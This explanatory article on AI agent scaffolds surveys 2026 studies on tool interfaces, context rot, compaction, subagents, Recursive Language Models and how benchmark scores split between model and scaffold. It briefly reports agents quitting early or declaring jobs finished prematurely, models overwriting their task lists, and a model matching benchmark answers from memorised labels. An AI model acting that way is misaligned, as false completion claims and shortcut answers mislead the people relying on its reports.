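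Changing the edit format raised Grok Code Fast 1's score from 6.7% to 68.3%, because most of its patches had been invalid even when the repair itself was right. The weakest models gained the most. The planted bugs were simple, such as a swapped operator, so editing was a bigger part of the task than in most real repairs. The benchmark therefore probably exaggerates how much the format matters in ordinary work, but it shows that a bad format can hide nearly all of a model's ability.

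*The Devil Is in the Interface* (Xu, Saghir and colleagues, 2026) went further in separating the interface from what the tools can do. It compared six interfaces with nearly the same capabilities, including a plain shell, a shell with simple file tools, and Python code in place of tool calls. Each of three models tried to resolve 65 bug reports ten times with each interface, 11,700 runs in all. Success rates were similar across the interfaces.

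The changes were in consistency and in the number of steps and tokens used. An agent that always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest has the same 50% success rate as one that solves every task half the time. But over nine attempts at each task, the first agent succeeds every time on half the tasks, and the second on only about 0.2% of them. For Qwen3Coder-30B, the weakest of the three models, adding the file tools raised the chance of nine successes in a row from 2.0% to 9.4%. Writing Python gave similar success rates with 41.6% fewer steps and 56.3% fewer tokens. Tools that only let the model record its thoughts made little difference.

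### Fifteen tools cut to two

Vercel's *We removed 80% of our agent's tools* is a popular argument for fewer tools. Vercel, a web-hosting company, had an internal agent that answered employees' questions by querying the company's business data. Its developers had built special tools for looking up tables, planning queries and checking syntax. They replaced nearly all of these with a shell, which let the model read the files describing the data, and kept the tool that ran the queries. The model, Claude Opus 4.5, stayed the same. Success rose from 80% to 100%, the average time fell from 275 to 77 seconds, and the agent used 37% fewer tokens.

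Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, list this as a cut from 15 tools to 2, though Vercel's published code for the old version lists 17. A bigger problem is that the test had only five questions, so the rise from 80% to 100% is one more right answer. An agent that is right 80% of the time would get all five right in about a third of such tests. Vercel also mentions a failed run of 100 steps by the old agent, but that can't be one of the five test runs, which averaged about 12 steps. The comparison is weak evidence for the gain in accuracy and somewhat better evidence for the gain in speed.

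The new agent also had more freedom, since a shell can do most of what the deleted tools did. Vercel says the change worked only because its data files were already clear and consistently named. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026) found similar savings on simulated office work. Agents with only specialised tools used a median of 19,600 tokens per task on tool calls and their results, compared with 9,000 for agents with a shell. About 92% to 93% of calls succeeded in both cases. With specialised tools, 16.2% of calls exactly repeated an earlier one, compared with 0.3% with a shell, possibly because one shell command can combine several operations.

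However, a shell is a poor substitute for a database. In *Testing if "bash is all you need"*, Goyal (2026) gave agents questions about software bug reports and proposed code changes. An agent that queried a database answered all of them correctly for $0.51, while an agent that searched the same data as files with a shell got 52.7% right for $3.34. The gap narrowed after the testers fixed slow commands and corrected five faulty questions or reference answers. An agent with both tools was consistently right because it checked its database results against the files, but it used about twice as many tokens as the database agent.

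Vercel's smaller agent also had both kinds of tool. Both cases therefore suggest that a few general tools can be enough if one of them suits the work.

### A scaffold rebuilt from parts

These cases change one tool or one whole system. In *Beyond the Model* (September 2026), Hu, Zhang and colleagues instead started from a plain scaffold, mini-swe-agent, and added the main parts of a modern one, separately and then together. They called the rebuilt version NanoHarness and ran it with two open-weight models, Qwen3.7-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on all 200 tasks of ProgramBench.

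In ProgramBench, the agent gets a working program without its source code and has to write a new program that behaves the same way. It can run the original on inputs of its choice, which Hu and colleagues call probing. Hidden tests then compare the two programs. Each run was limited to 300 steps, and the models did not use extended reasoning.

Hu and colleagues added these parts:

- The tool registry provides commands to read, write, edit and find files, in addition to the shell.
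- Context compression shortens old or very large material in the context.
- Planning keeps a to-do list of at most ten items.
- Skills are six short guides, on subjects such as build problems and failed tests.
- General subagents cover the usual stages of software work, such as requirements, design, coding and repair.
- Task-specific subagents study how the original program behaves, compare the new program's output with it, and review the final submission.

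The table shows the changes in score, in percentage points, and in the number of tokens the model read. The plain scaffold scored 42.88 with Qwen and 45.14 with DeepSeek. For three of the parts, Hu and colleagues describe the score change without giving a figure.

| Part added | Score, Qwen3.7-Max | Score, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Tokens read, Qwen | Tokens read, DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-specific subagents | +5.91 | +4.46 | +7% | −10% |
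| Tool registry | +4.57 | +3.54 | +8% | +19% |
| Planning | small gain | small gain | +21% | +4% |
| Skills | gain | larger gain than Qwen's | +13% | +3% |
| General subagents | loss | loss | +10% | +52% |
| Context compression | −4.86 | −3.85 | −54% | −77% |
| All parts together | +7.37 | +6.21 | +16% | +7% |

Dividing the work among subagents is not enough to help. Both the general and the task-specific subagents made many more tool calls than the plain scaffold. The general ones followed the stages of a typical software project, and Hu and colleagues think that coordinating them took effort and produced documents that didn't fit the task. The task-specific ones worked on finding out exactly what the original program does, which determines the score.

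Individual runs support this explanation. When rebuilding jq, a tool for processing data files, the agent with the plain scaffold probed the original program 133 times and passed 24.7% of the tests. With NanoHarness, it probed 43 times and passed 68.2%. On a calendar program, the agent with the plain scaffold made only 3 probes before it started writing code, and it passed 61.7% of the tests. With NanoHarness, it made 45 probes and passed 75.2%. The better scaffold reduced aimless probing in the first case and hasty coding in the second.

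Context compression saved the most tokens and did the most damage. Hu and colleagues attribute the damage to the loss of requirements and debugging details that the agent needed later. The agents stopped much sooner, after 62 steps instead of 104 with Qwen and 54 instead of 142 with DeepSeek. The compression module also moves large tool outputs into files and leaves only a short preview. That step may have done more harm than the summaries, because the average prompt in the plain scaffold was about 38,000 tokens for Qwen and 71,000 for DeepSeek, far below the module's limit of 350,000.

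The full set of parts gained only slightly more than the best single part. Tested separately with Qwen, the tool registry and the task-specific subagents gained a total of 10.5 points, while the full set gained 7.4. Part of the difference must come from overlap between the parts or from the harmful parts, which the full set includes. Hu and colleagues did not test a version with only the helpful parts. With Qwen, NanoHarness achieved 78% of the gain from Claude Code, a commercial scaffold, and with DeepSeek, 81%.

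Other studies confirm that gains from separate parts of a scaffold don't add up. *Harness^2* (2026) describes a method for improving a scaffold automatically, which raised Gemini 3.5 Flash from 72.4 to 80.8 on a set of coding, web and office tasks. Removing the skills from the improved scaffold lowered the score by 5.3 points, removing the scripts lowered it by 3.7, and removing the prompt changes lowered it by 1.5. These losses total 10.5 points, more than the overall gain of 8.4, so some of the parts depended on each other. A figure such as "skills add five points" therefore applies only to the scaffold, model and tasks it was measured on.

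NanoHarness was tested by its own developers on one benchmark with two models, and its parts could rank differently on a task that needs less exploration.

### What a larger model could not replace

A scaffold can improve results by using more computation, catching errors, and giving the model access to things it lacks. A larger model could replace each of these functions to a different degree.

Extra computing is the easiest part of a scaffold for a better model to replace. Retries and additional steps make up for a low chance of success on each attempt, and such a model starts with a higher chance. More computing also doesn't guarantee a better result. General subagents made DeepSeek read 52% more tokens and lowered its score.

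A larger model can replace only part of a scaffold's error catching. It would probably copy the indentation correctly in the shop's code, making the error message unnecessary. But a model sees only what the scaffold puts in its context, so it can't respond to a failed test that the scaffold doesn't report. Zhang and colleagues argue from this that recovery from errors depends on the scaffold and doesn't improve with a better model. However, the model still has to work out the repair, and a better model should do that better.

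Even a model that never made careless mistakes would have to run the tests to be sure the new discount rule works, because that can depend on the checkout page, the installed software and the customer database.

Arithmetic falls in between. Multiplying two 20-digit numbers by hand takes 400 single-digit multiplications. A model that gets each one right 99.9% of the time would get all of them right 67% of the time, and at 99.99% it would get them all right 96% of the time. A larger model can get closer to perfect accuracy, but a calculator is already exact and uses almost no compute.

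A larger model can't replace access to files and current facts. In their survey of agents, *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026) point out that a model doesn't determine what it can observe, which actions it may take or where it stores its work. The shop's private code was not in the model's training data, and today's orders did not exist when training ended.

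Component studies hardly measure this benefit, because even their plainest agent has a shell. NanoHarness's gain of six to seven points is in addition to what the shell provides. Yang and colleagues' results give a rough idea of the benefit's size. GPT-4 Turbo solved 2.7% of the tasks when it received files chosen by a text search and wrote one repair without running anything. It solved 11.0% with a shell and a loop, and 18.0% with SWE-agent's better interface. The step from 2.7% to 11.0% combines access with much more computing, since the cost per solved task rose from $0.13 to $1.46. But even with more computing, the first system could not have opened a file that the search had missed.

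## Why does context need managing when context windows are large?

Every tool call adds its result to the history, so an agent's context grows as it works. A job of 100 steps that each add 2,000 tokens produces 200,000 tokens, which fits within the million-token windows of several models released in 2026. Scaffolds should still rarely keep the full history, because models use a long context less accurately than a short one, and because processing the history again at every step costs money.

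### Why accuracy falls as context grows

A language model combines the tokens in its context through a computation called attention. For each new token, attention divides a fixed total weight among the earlier tokens, and tokens with a larger share affect the output more. To fix the shop's discount bug, the model must give the faulty line a large share.

Anthropic gives two causes for context rot, the developers' term for the loss of accuracy in long contexts. The number of token pairs grows with the square of the context's length, from a million at 1,000 tokens to ten billion at 100,000, which makes it harder for the model to relate them. Training text also contains far more short sequences than long ones, so models learn the links between distant tokens less well.

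The best-known experiments are in Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025). A common test hides one sentence, the needle, in a long document and asks a question about it. Models score almost perfectly, but the question usually repeats the needle's words. Chroma kept each question and needle fixed and changed only the amount of text around them. It tested 18 models at eight lengths, with the needle in eleven positions. Accuracy fell with length in every experiment, and faster when the question and the needle were less alike in meaning. The better models answered the same questions well in short contexts, so the questions were not too hard.

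Chroma also added distractors, which are sentences similar to the needle that don't answer the question. The question was about the best writing advice the narrator got from a college classmate. One distractor contained a professor's advice, and another a high-school classmate's. One distractor lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and the loss grew as the input got longer. Chroma sells search software for AI systems, so it has an interest in the result, but it published its code.

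*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (November 2026) argues that competing material causes most of the harm in long contexts. The paper tested how well five small open models looked up facts in contexts of 512 to 32,000 tokens, filling the same positions with either neutral text or statements in the same format as the right fact. With neutral text, four of the models stayed between 97% and 100% accurate up to 4,000 tokens, and one of them did so up to 32,000. A few contradictory sentences removed most of that model's accuracy. Over 126,473 trials, the share of attention on the right fact explained 35% to 58% of the variation in loss, while length explained 2% to 8%.

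These models have at most 3 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for a leading model with a million tokens of context. But an agent's history is full of competing material. After an hour of work on the shop's code, the history might contain three versions of the pricing file, only the last of which is current.

### What 2026 models still show

Newer models still lose accuracy near the end of a million-token window. In the MRCR v2 test, a model reads a long conversation containing eight similar requests and must reproduce the reply to a particular one. In GraphWalks, it searches a network of linked points. The MRCR figures come from CodingFleet, a software vendor, and the GraphWalks figures from Agentpedia, which quotes Anthropic's safety documentation.

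| Model | Test | Score at up to 256,000 tokens | Score at 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | MRCR v2 | 84.9 | 26.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | GraphWalks | 85.9 | 68.1 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | GraphWalks | 91.1 | 79.4 |

The GraphWalks drop may overstate context rot, because a longer input also contains a bigger network to search.

Models with equal context windows can differ widely in how well they use them. *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026), a survey from March, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76% on MRCR v2 at a million tokens, GPT-5.4 scored 36.6% between 512,000 and a million, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 24.5%. Newer versions don't always score higher. CodingFleet puts Claude Opus 4.7 at 32.2%, less than half its predecessor's score, while GPT-5.5 reached 74.0%.

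Models also struggle with long documents in practical work. Artificial Analysis' *MLCR-AA* tests reasoning over long, fragmented medical records, and the best model, Claude Fable 5.2, passes 43.9% of the tasks. The test has no version with short records, so it's unclear how much of the difficulty comes from the records' length and how much from the medicine.

### The cost of rereading

Because the scaffold sends the whole history at every step, the total grows much faster than the history itself. If each of n steps adds s tokens, the model reads

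s + 2s + … + ns = s·n(n + 1)/2

tokens in total. For 100 steps of 2,000 tokens, that is 2,000 × 5,050, or 10.1 million. Twice as many steps would take about four times as many tokens.

Suppose the scaffold instead replaces the history with a 2,000-token summary every 25 steps. The model reads 2,000 × 325 = 650,000 tokens in the first 25 steps. In each later group of 25, it also reads the summary at every step, which adds 50,000 tokens and brings the group's total to 700,000. Over all 100 steps, the model reads 650,000 + 3 × 700,000 = 2.75 million tokens. Writing the three summaries adds about 154,000 more, because the model has to read the history once more each time.

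Prompt caching reduces the savings from summaries. If cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, the run costs as much as 1.19 million full-price tokens without summaries and 0.46 million with them. Summaries then save about 60% of the reading cost instead of 73%.

### What a summary can lose

The model writes a summary before it is clear which details later steps will need. In the shop's code, the checkout page has its own copy of the faulty comparison. An early search might list both places, but the summary might record only that the discount rule is in the pricing file. The agent would then fix only that copy. Losses also build up with repeated summaries. If each summary has a 90% chance of keeping a given detail, the detail has a 73% chance of surviving three summaries and a 35% chance of surviving ten.

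Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Context Engineering*, recorded an extreme case in which an agent kept a collection of lessons and rewrote all of it after every task. After 60 tasks, the collection held 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. The next rewrite shrank the collection to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% that the agent achieved with no lessons.

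A rule missing from an agent's context can be harder to notice than a missing fact. *Long-running AI agents quietly drop compliance rules* (Anand, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent that checks a company's records for several days. The rules from the start of the job drop out of its context, it keeps producing results without an error message, and an audit finds the problem weeks later. A scaffold can prevent this by restoring the rules word for word whenever it shortens the history.

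Even so, summaries are often good enough. According to Le Fil IA's *Des chercheurs de Nvidia jugent que les très grandes fenêtres de contexte* (2026), Nvidia researchers found that regular summaries combined with keyword search usually performed as well as keeping the full context, at a fraction of the cost. The search lets the agent recover details that the summary dropped. However, compressing the context lowered scores on ProgramBench, where the agent needed many exact details.

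### Techniques for managing context

*Context Scaling* (Qiu, 2026) distinguishes four ways context can fail a model. The information may be unavailable, it may be distorted, the system may select the wrong parts, or the model may have it and not use it. A larger window lets the system select less strictly, but it can't supply missing information and may make the information that is there harder to use.

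A short system prompt is the simplest technique. Anthropic recommends starting with a minimal prompt and the best available model, then adding instructions and examples to fix failures that appear in testing. A long list of if-then rules breaks easily, while vague advice gives the model too little guidance. Breunig (2026), in *The State of Context Engineering*, expects clear and consistent instructions to stay difficult however good models become, since people also misunderstand each other's instructions.

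Many programmers add a standing instruction file to their projects, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, and coding agents can generate one automatically. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four combinations of agent and model with and without such files. Generated files lowered the success rate by 0.5% on 300 tasks from popular projects and by 2% on 138 tasks from lesser-known ones, though both differences could easily be due to chance. The files also raised costs by 20% and 23% respectively, and these increases are unlikely to be due to chance.

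The agents mostly followed the instructions in the files, so they explored and tested more, but they didn't solve more tasks. Files written by the projects' own developers raised success by 2.4%, which could also be due to chance, though they did significantly better than generated files. Gloaguen and colleagues advise leaving out generated files and limiting hand-written ones to requirements that an agent can't find elsewhere, such as unusual conventions. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (July 2026), a study of three Python projects, also detected no gain in correctness, though it could not rule out a gain smaller than 10 to 15 points. Supplying the instructions selectively did reduce unnecessary runs of the full test suite.

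Fetching material when needed keeps most of it out of the window. The context holds only file names, saved queries or links, and the model uses tools to load what they point to. A file's name and location can also indicate its purpose, since a test_utils.py in a tests folder probably serves a different purpose from one among the main code. Claude Code loads CLAUDE.md at the start and searches for other files as it works. Searching takes longer than reading prepared material, and an agent can waste context on dead ends.

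For compaction, Claude Code has the model summarise the history, keeping design decisions, unsolved bugs and implementation details. The agent continues with the summary and the five files it opened most recently. Anthropic advises developers to start with a summarising prompt that captures everything relevant, then revise it to leave out what isn't needed.

Clearing old tool results is a milder form of compaction. An agent rarely needs the raw output of a search from 80 steps earlier, and it can usually run the search again. If each step adds 2,000 tokens, 1,500 of them tool output, and the scaffold keeps only the last ten results, the context at step 100 holds 65,000 tokens instead of 200,000.

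An agent can record its progress in files, which survive any change to the context window, and read them later. Claude did this when it played Pokémon. Without instructions on how to organise its notes, it kept maps, lists of achievements and counts of training steps, and used them to continue for hours after its context was cleared. According to Agentic AI's *Context Engineering*, Manus, which makes a general-purpose agent, also has the agent recite its to-do list, which brings its goals back to the end of the context.

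Subagents keep long searches out of the main agent's window, but their reports, like summaries, can leave out something the main agent needed.

Prompt caching works better when the beginning of the context stays the same. Manus treats cache reuse as its most important metric, so it blocks tools that an agent shouldn't use instead of deleting their descriptions. Clearing old results reduces cache reuse, because if the scaffold removes the output of step 5, the system has to process everything after it again. Clearing many results at once therefore requires less reprocessing than clearing one at every step.

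### Work across many windows

Some jobs are too long to fit in a single context window. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* describes a setup in which a first agent prepares the project and a series of later agents builds it, each starting with an empty window.

The first agent turns the request into a list of features and creates a progress file, a start-up script and a Git repository, which records every change to the code. Maxim's *The Discipline Layer* reports that the list for a copy of the claude.ai website had more than 200 features, all marked as failing. The list stops a later agent from declaring the job finished because much of the site already works. A talk published by AI Engineer (2026) explains that Anthropic chose JSON, a strict data format, because its models were less likely to overwrite a list written that way.

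Each later agent reads the progress file and the Git history, works on one feature, and updates the records for the next agent. Anything left out of these records is lost, so the method depends on how well the agents keep them.

Compaction lets one agent continue with a shortened history, but some models wrapped up work early as they approached what they took to be their context limit. Anthropic calls this "context anxiety". In Claude Sonnet 4.5 it was so strong that compaction alone did not fix it, but starting a fresh context window did. Claude Opus 4.5 mostly did not do this, and Anthropic went back to one continuous session with automatic compaction.

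### A team of researchers

Web research suits subagents better than most coding does, because many searches can run at the same time. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a lead agent that plans the work and saves the plan outside its context window, because the system cuts off contexts longer than 200,000 tokens. The lead agent then starts subagents, gives each one a question, and uses their findings to decide whether to search further. A separate agent adds the citations.

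A multi-agent system with Claude Opus 4 as the lead and Claude Sonnet 4 as the subagents beat a single Claude Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on Anthropic's internal research test. This is a relative gain, for example from 30% to 57%. One task was to find every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The multi-agent system divided up the companies and found the answer, while the single agent searched them one at a time and failed.

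A single agent uses about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and a multi-agent system about 15 times as many, so the team also needed nearly four times the tokens of one agent. On BrowseComp, a web research test, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. The 90.2% gain therefore combines the benefit of separate windows with that of more inference compute, and the comparison doesn't show how much comes from each.

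Coordinating the subagents also caused failures. Early versions started 50 subagents for simple questions. When the lead agent gave a vague instruction to research the semiconductor shortage, one subagent studied the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on current supply chains. Anthropic says the design suits valuable tasks with many independent parts, and that most coding tasks have too few independent parts.

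### Agentic Context Engineering

A model can also write its own instructions from experience. In Agentic Context Engineering (ACE), the model attempts a task in one call, examines the attempt for lessons in a second, and turns the lessons into short playbook entries in a third. An entry might be a warning that a certain app returns its results one page at a time. Each entry has an identifier and counts of how often it helped or misled. Ordinary code adds new entries and removes duplicates, so the model never rewrites the whole playbook and can't reduce it to a short summary that loses detail.

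Zhang, Hu and colleagues tested ACE on AppWorld, where an agent operates simulated everyday apps such as email. The open-weight model DeepSeek-V3.1 filled all three roles, so the lessons did not come from a stronger model. ACE raised the average score from 42.4 to 59.4. The score still reached 57.2 when the model learned without correct answers, using only signals such as whether its code ran. GEPA, a method that searches for one good prompt, reached 46.4.

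ACE depends on reliable feedback. On a test of labelling financial documents, it raised accuracy from 70.7% to 78.3% when it could use the correct answers to prepare its playbook. When it had to learn during the test without them, accuracy fell to 67.3% because wrong lessons entered the playbook.

The advice to keep context small doesn't necessarily apply to ACE's long playbooks, because their entries are selected for the task, whereas the distractors in Chroma's experiments were chosen to mislead. The playbook also stays mostly unchanged between calls, so most of it can be cached. In a test with GPT-5.1, 91.8% of the input tokens came from the cache, which cut the input bill by 82.6%.

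A successor, *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026), lets the model improve both the context and the procedure for building it. It reached higher accuracy than ACE on its training tasks with 4.8 times fewer attempts. The contexts it built ranged from 1,500 to 86,000 tokens, so the best length varied greatly between tasks.

### Recursive Language Models

Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, keep a long input out of the window altogether. Suppose the input is a list of thousands of questions, and the task is to find the most common type. A Recursive Language Model (RLM) might work like this:

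1. The scaffold stores the list as a variable in a Python session and tells the model only its length and how it begins.
2. The model prints a few lines to see the format.
3. It writes a loop that sends a hundred questions at a time to another model, which labels each one by type.
4. The code counts the labels, and the model returns the result.

The table compares GPT-5 alone with two ways of managing its context. The RLM used GPT-5-mini for the calls inside the loop. The compaction agent used the even smaller GPT-5-nano to write its summaries, which may have weakened the agent.

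| Task | Input length in tokens | GPT-5 alone | With compaction | As an RLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQA (questions about a codebase) | 23,000 to 4.2 million | 24.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 |
| BrowseComp-Plus (questions across 1,000 documents) | 6 to 11 million | 0.0 | 70.5 | 91.3 |
| OOLONG (labelling and counting nearly every line) | 131,000 | 44.0 | 46.0 | 56.0 |
| OOLONG-Pairs (comparing nearly every pair of lines) | 32,000 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 58.0 |

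The largest gain over compaction came on the task with the shortest input, OOLONG-Pairs. The input fits easily into GPT-5's window, but a summary can't help when the answer depends on nearly every pair of lines. For the first two tasks, most of the benefit came from moving the text out of the window. When OpenCode, an ordinary coding agent, could read the input from a file, it scored 64.0 and 94.0 on those tasks, slightly better than the RLM, but only 4.8 on OOLONG-Pairs.

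RLMs depend heavily on the model's ability to write code. Allowing the inner calls to make further calls raised GPT-5's score on OOLONG-Pairs from 58.0 to 65.5, and a third level raised it to 76.0. With Qwen3-Coder, a second level lowered the OOLONG score from 48.0 to 26.0, because its syntax errors spread to the inner calls. The much smaller Qwen3-8B performed poorly as an RLM. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab improved its results by a median of 28% by training it on about 1,000 examples from a larger model.

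*Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (March 2026) proves that recursion to a fixed depth is only as powerful as managing a single context, for instance by summarising, while deep recursion can solve problems that need exponentially many steps. This holds in principle, but current models often make mistakes long before reaching such depths.

*Think, But Don't Overthink* (Wang, 2026) repeated some of the experiments with two other open-weight models. DeepSeek v3.2 rose from 0% to 42.1% on OOLONG, but it scored zero without an RLM because it presented the answers it found in the wrong format. Kimi K2 scored 86.6% on its own and fell to 60.0% as an RLM. When the task was only to find one phrase in a long text, both models were perfect alone and did worse as RLMs. With two levels of calls, DeepSeek's accuracy on this task fell to 70%, and its average time rose from 3.6 to 344.5 seconds.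 Asked for the "magic numbers" hidden in a text, it once listed the magic numbers of nuclear physics instead. Wang ran only 20 examples per condition, once each, but drops this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

Newer models have also made OOLONG less reliable as a test. *LCM* (2026), which tests another method of context management, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 recognised the public dataset behind the questions and matched all 3,182 of them to their known labels. The paper excluded runs in which a model did this, since a model that already knows the labels doesn't need to read the context.

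## How much of an agent's score comes from its scaffold?

A model can score far higher in a scaffold, such as a Recursive Language Model, than it does alone. Leaderboards usually list these scores under the model's name, although the scaffold contributed to them. Researchers measure how much each contributes by running several models in several scaffolds on the same tasks and comparing the scores.

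### Splitting a score

Suppose two models attempt the same tasks in a plain scaffold and in a full-featured one, with these invented results:

| | Plain scaffold | Full scaffold | Gain from the full scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 | 60 | 20 |
| Model B | 55 | 65 | 10 |
| Gain from model B | 15 | 5 | |

The model effect is the average gain from replacing model A with model B, (15 + 5)/2 = 10 points. The scaffold effect is the average gain from replacing the plain scaffold with the full one, (20 + 10)/2 = 15 points. The interaction is the scaffold gain for model B minus the scaffold gain for model A, 10 − 20 = −10 points.

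With an interaction this large, how much credit each upgrade gets depends on which comes first. A company that moves from model A in the plain scaffold to model B in the full one gains 25 points. If it changes the model first, the model seems to contribute 15 points and the scaffold 10. If it changes the scaffold first, the scaffold seems to contribute 20 and the model 5. Averaged over the two orders, the model contributes 10 points and the scaffold 15. A test with only one model would miss the interaction and show a scaffold gain of 20 points with model A or 10 with model B.

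For larger grids, Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, write each score as a sum:

y = μ + α + β + γ + ε

Here y is the score of one model in one scaffold on one run, and μ is the average of all the scores. α is the difference between the model's average score and μ, and β is the same difference for the scaffold. γ is the part of the pairing's average score that μ, α and β don't account for, and ε is the difference between the run's score and the pairing's average. Squaring α, β, γ and ε and adding up the squares of each over all runs shows how much of the total variation comes from each source.

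In the invented table, μ is 55. The two models' averages are 5 points above and below it, the two scaffolds' averages are 7.5 points above and below it, and each pairing's score differs by 2.5 points from the sum of the other terms. Squared and added up over the four cells, these differences come to 100 for the models, 225 for the scaffolds and 25 for the interaction. The scaffold therefore explains 64% of the variation, the model 29% and the interaction 7%. The table has no ε because each pairing ran once, so any luck in those runs would be counted in the other three shares.

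### Studies that credit the scaffold

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) records the accuracy and cost of agents on benchmarks that include software engineering, web browsing and scientific work. Gundlach and colleagues analysed its results for 18 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and DeepSeek. HAL typically runs a model both in a general scaffold, where the model acts only by writing Python code, and in a specialist scaffold made for the benchmark.

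Cost and benchmark alone explained about half the variation in agents' scores (adjusted R² of 0.519). Adding the scaffold's identity improved the prediction more than adding the model's identity did. In the strongest cases, a specialist scaffold matched the general one's accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost. The paper estimates that the price of a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold a year, so a hundredfold saving is equivalent to roughly two years of progress.

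This result is about accuracy at a given price, so if two scaffolds solve equally many tasks but one costs a hundred times more, the analysis counts a large scaffold effect. On ScienceAgentBench, the specialist scaffold made models both cheaper and more accurate. On GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, it improved some models and made others worse.

*How good is your harness?*, a paper at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, uses a statistical method to separate the effects of models and scaffolds on Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores. Picking the best scaffold raised scores about as much as picking the best model, and some scaffolds suited some models better than others. In their own analysis of the leaderboard, Guo and colleagues also find gaps between scaffolds much larger than the usual standard errors. They argue that the scaffold alone doesn't explain the scores, because agents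 also need a model that is good at planning, coding and debugging.

Zhang and colleagues make the strongest claim for scaffolds in the position paper *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*. They call the scaffold the "binding constraint" on long tasks, meaning that, among comparable leading models, the choice of scaffold often affects scores more than the choice of model. They tested this with three scaffolds on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, running each pairing of model and scaffold twice. The minimal scaffold had no retries, context compression or error recovery. The improved one added compression and retries, and the full one also checked the agent's work and could return to an earlier state.

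| Model | Minimal scaffold | Improved scaffold | Full scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

Changing the scaffold moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model within one scaffold moved the score by 2.5 to 5 points. On average, the variance between scaffolds was 7.8 times the variance between models. Under the method from the invented table, the scaffold accounts for 88% of the variation, the interaction between scaffold and model for 9%, and the model for 3%.

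The paper also reports six cases out of nine in which two models swapped places when the scaffold changed. Those swaps are weak evidence, because the three models' averages are within two points of one another, and rankings that close can change by luck alone.

### Studies in which the scaffold mostly changed the cost

By contrast, another ICML 2026 study, *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026), found no clear difference in pass rates between scaffolds. It tested Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5 in three open-source scaffolds, Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands, on 50 command-line tasks. Qwen solved 48% to 50% of the tasks and MiniMax 38% to 46%. A model's pass rate differed by 0 to 8 points between any two scaffolds, and the confidence interval for even the largest gap reached zero. Token use per solved task varied about 40-fold, from 28,142 for Qwen in Goose to 1.15 million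 for Qwen in OpenCode.

The factor of 40 is probably too high. Goose's figure is roughly 13,000 tokens per attempt, or just over 700 for each of about 18 turns. A scaffold that sends its instructions and history at every turn should need far more, so Goose's counter may leave out resent text. Vats and Golev list differences in token accounting among the likely causes.

Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, measured cost more consistently, by applying one price list per model to each run's own token counts. They ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent on the 45 hardest tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Unlike most comparisons, theirs also included a rerun of the same model in the same scaffold with nothing changed. For any two runs, they counted the tasks that only one of them solved. A rerun changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, a different scaffold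 also changed 13%, and a different model changed 26%.

Differences of a few points between scaffolds are therefore hard to distinguish from luck. On the 45 hard tasks, a study would detect a true difference of 13 points only about half the time. Even with 445 tasks, the true difference would have to be about 5 points for a study to detect it four times in five. In one of Liu and Han's runs with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 3.4 points, which was statistically significant. Over two runs, the lead was 1.8 points and no longer significant.

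Four of the models also ran on most of the remaining tasks. Averaged over these four models, the scores with Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to 1.2. The difference was this small even though Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions at every step and mini-SWE-agent sends about 800.

Costs differed between scaffolds by less than 10% for some models and by a factor of three to four for GLM-5.3-Flash. With that model, Claude Code succeeded in 41 of 90 attempts and OpenCode in 36, a difference that could be due to chance, but each solved task cost 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 yuan in OpenCode.

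These results are closer to those of Gundlach and colleagues than the headline findings suggest. Both studies find that scaffolds can change the cost of solving a task severalfold. They disagree mainly about accuracy, and the HAL comparison includes scaffolds that some models could barely use. Gundlach and colleagues also speculate that Claude models do especially well in Claude Code because Anthropic can train them inside it. Liu and Han found little sign of such an advantage with Claude Opus 5.5. On the 45 hard tasks, it solved 36, 37 and 36 in three runs in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. On easier tasks, Claude Code led by about two points, which was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

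### The same scaffold can help one model and hurt another

*SciWorkBench* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 98 tasks from laboratory science, such as deciding which explanation best fits a set of raw measurements. Four models ran in both Claude Code and Codex. The scores are averages out of 100.

| Model | Claude Code | Codex | Claude Code minus Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 47.0 | 32.9 | +14.1 |
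| Kimi K3 | 47.4 | 40.8 | +6.6 |
| Seed2.1 Pro | 32.0 | 37.6 | −5.6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 22.1 | 37.6 | −15.5 |

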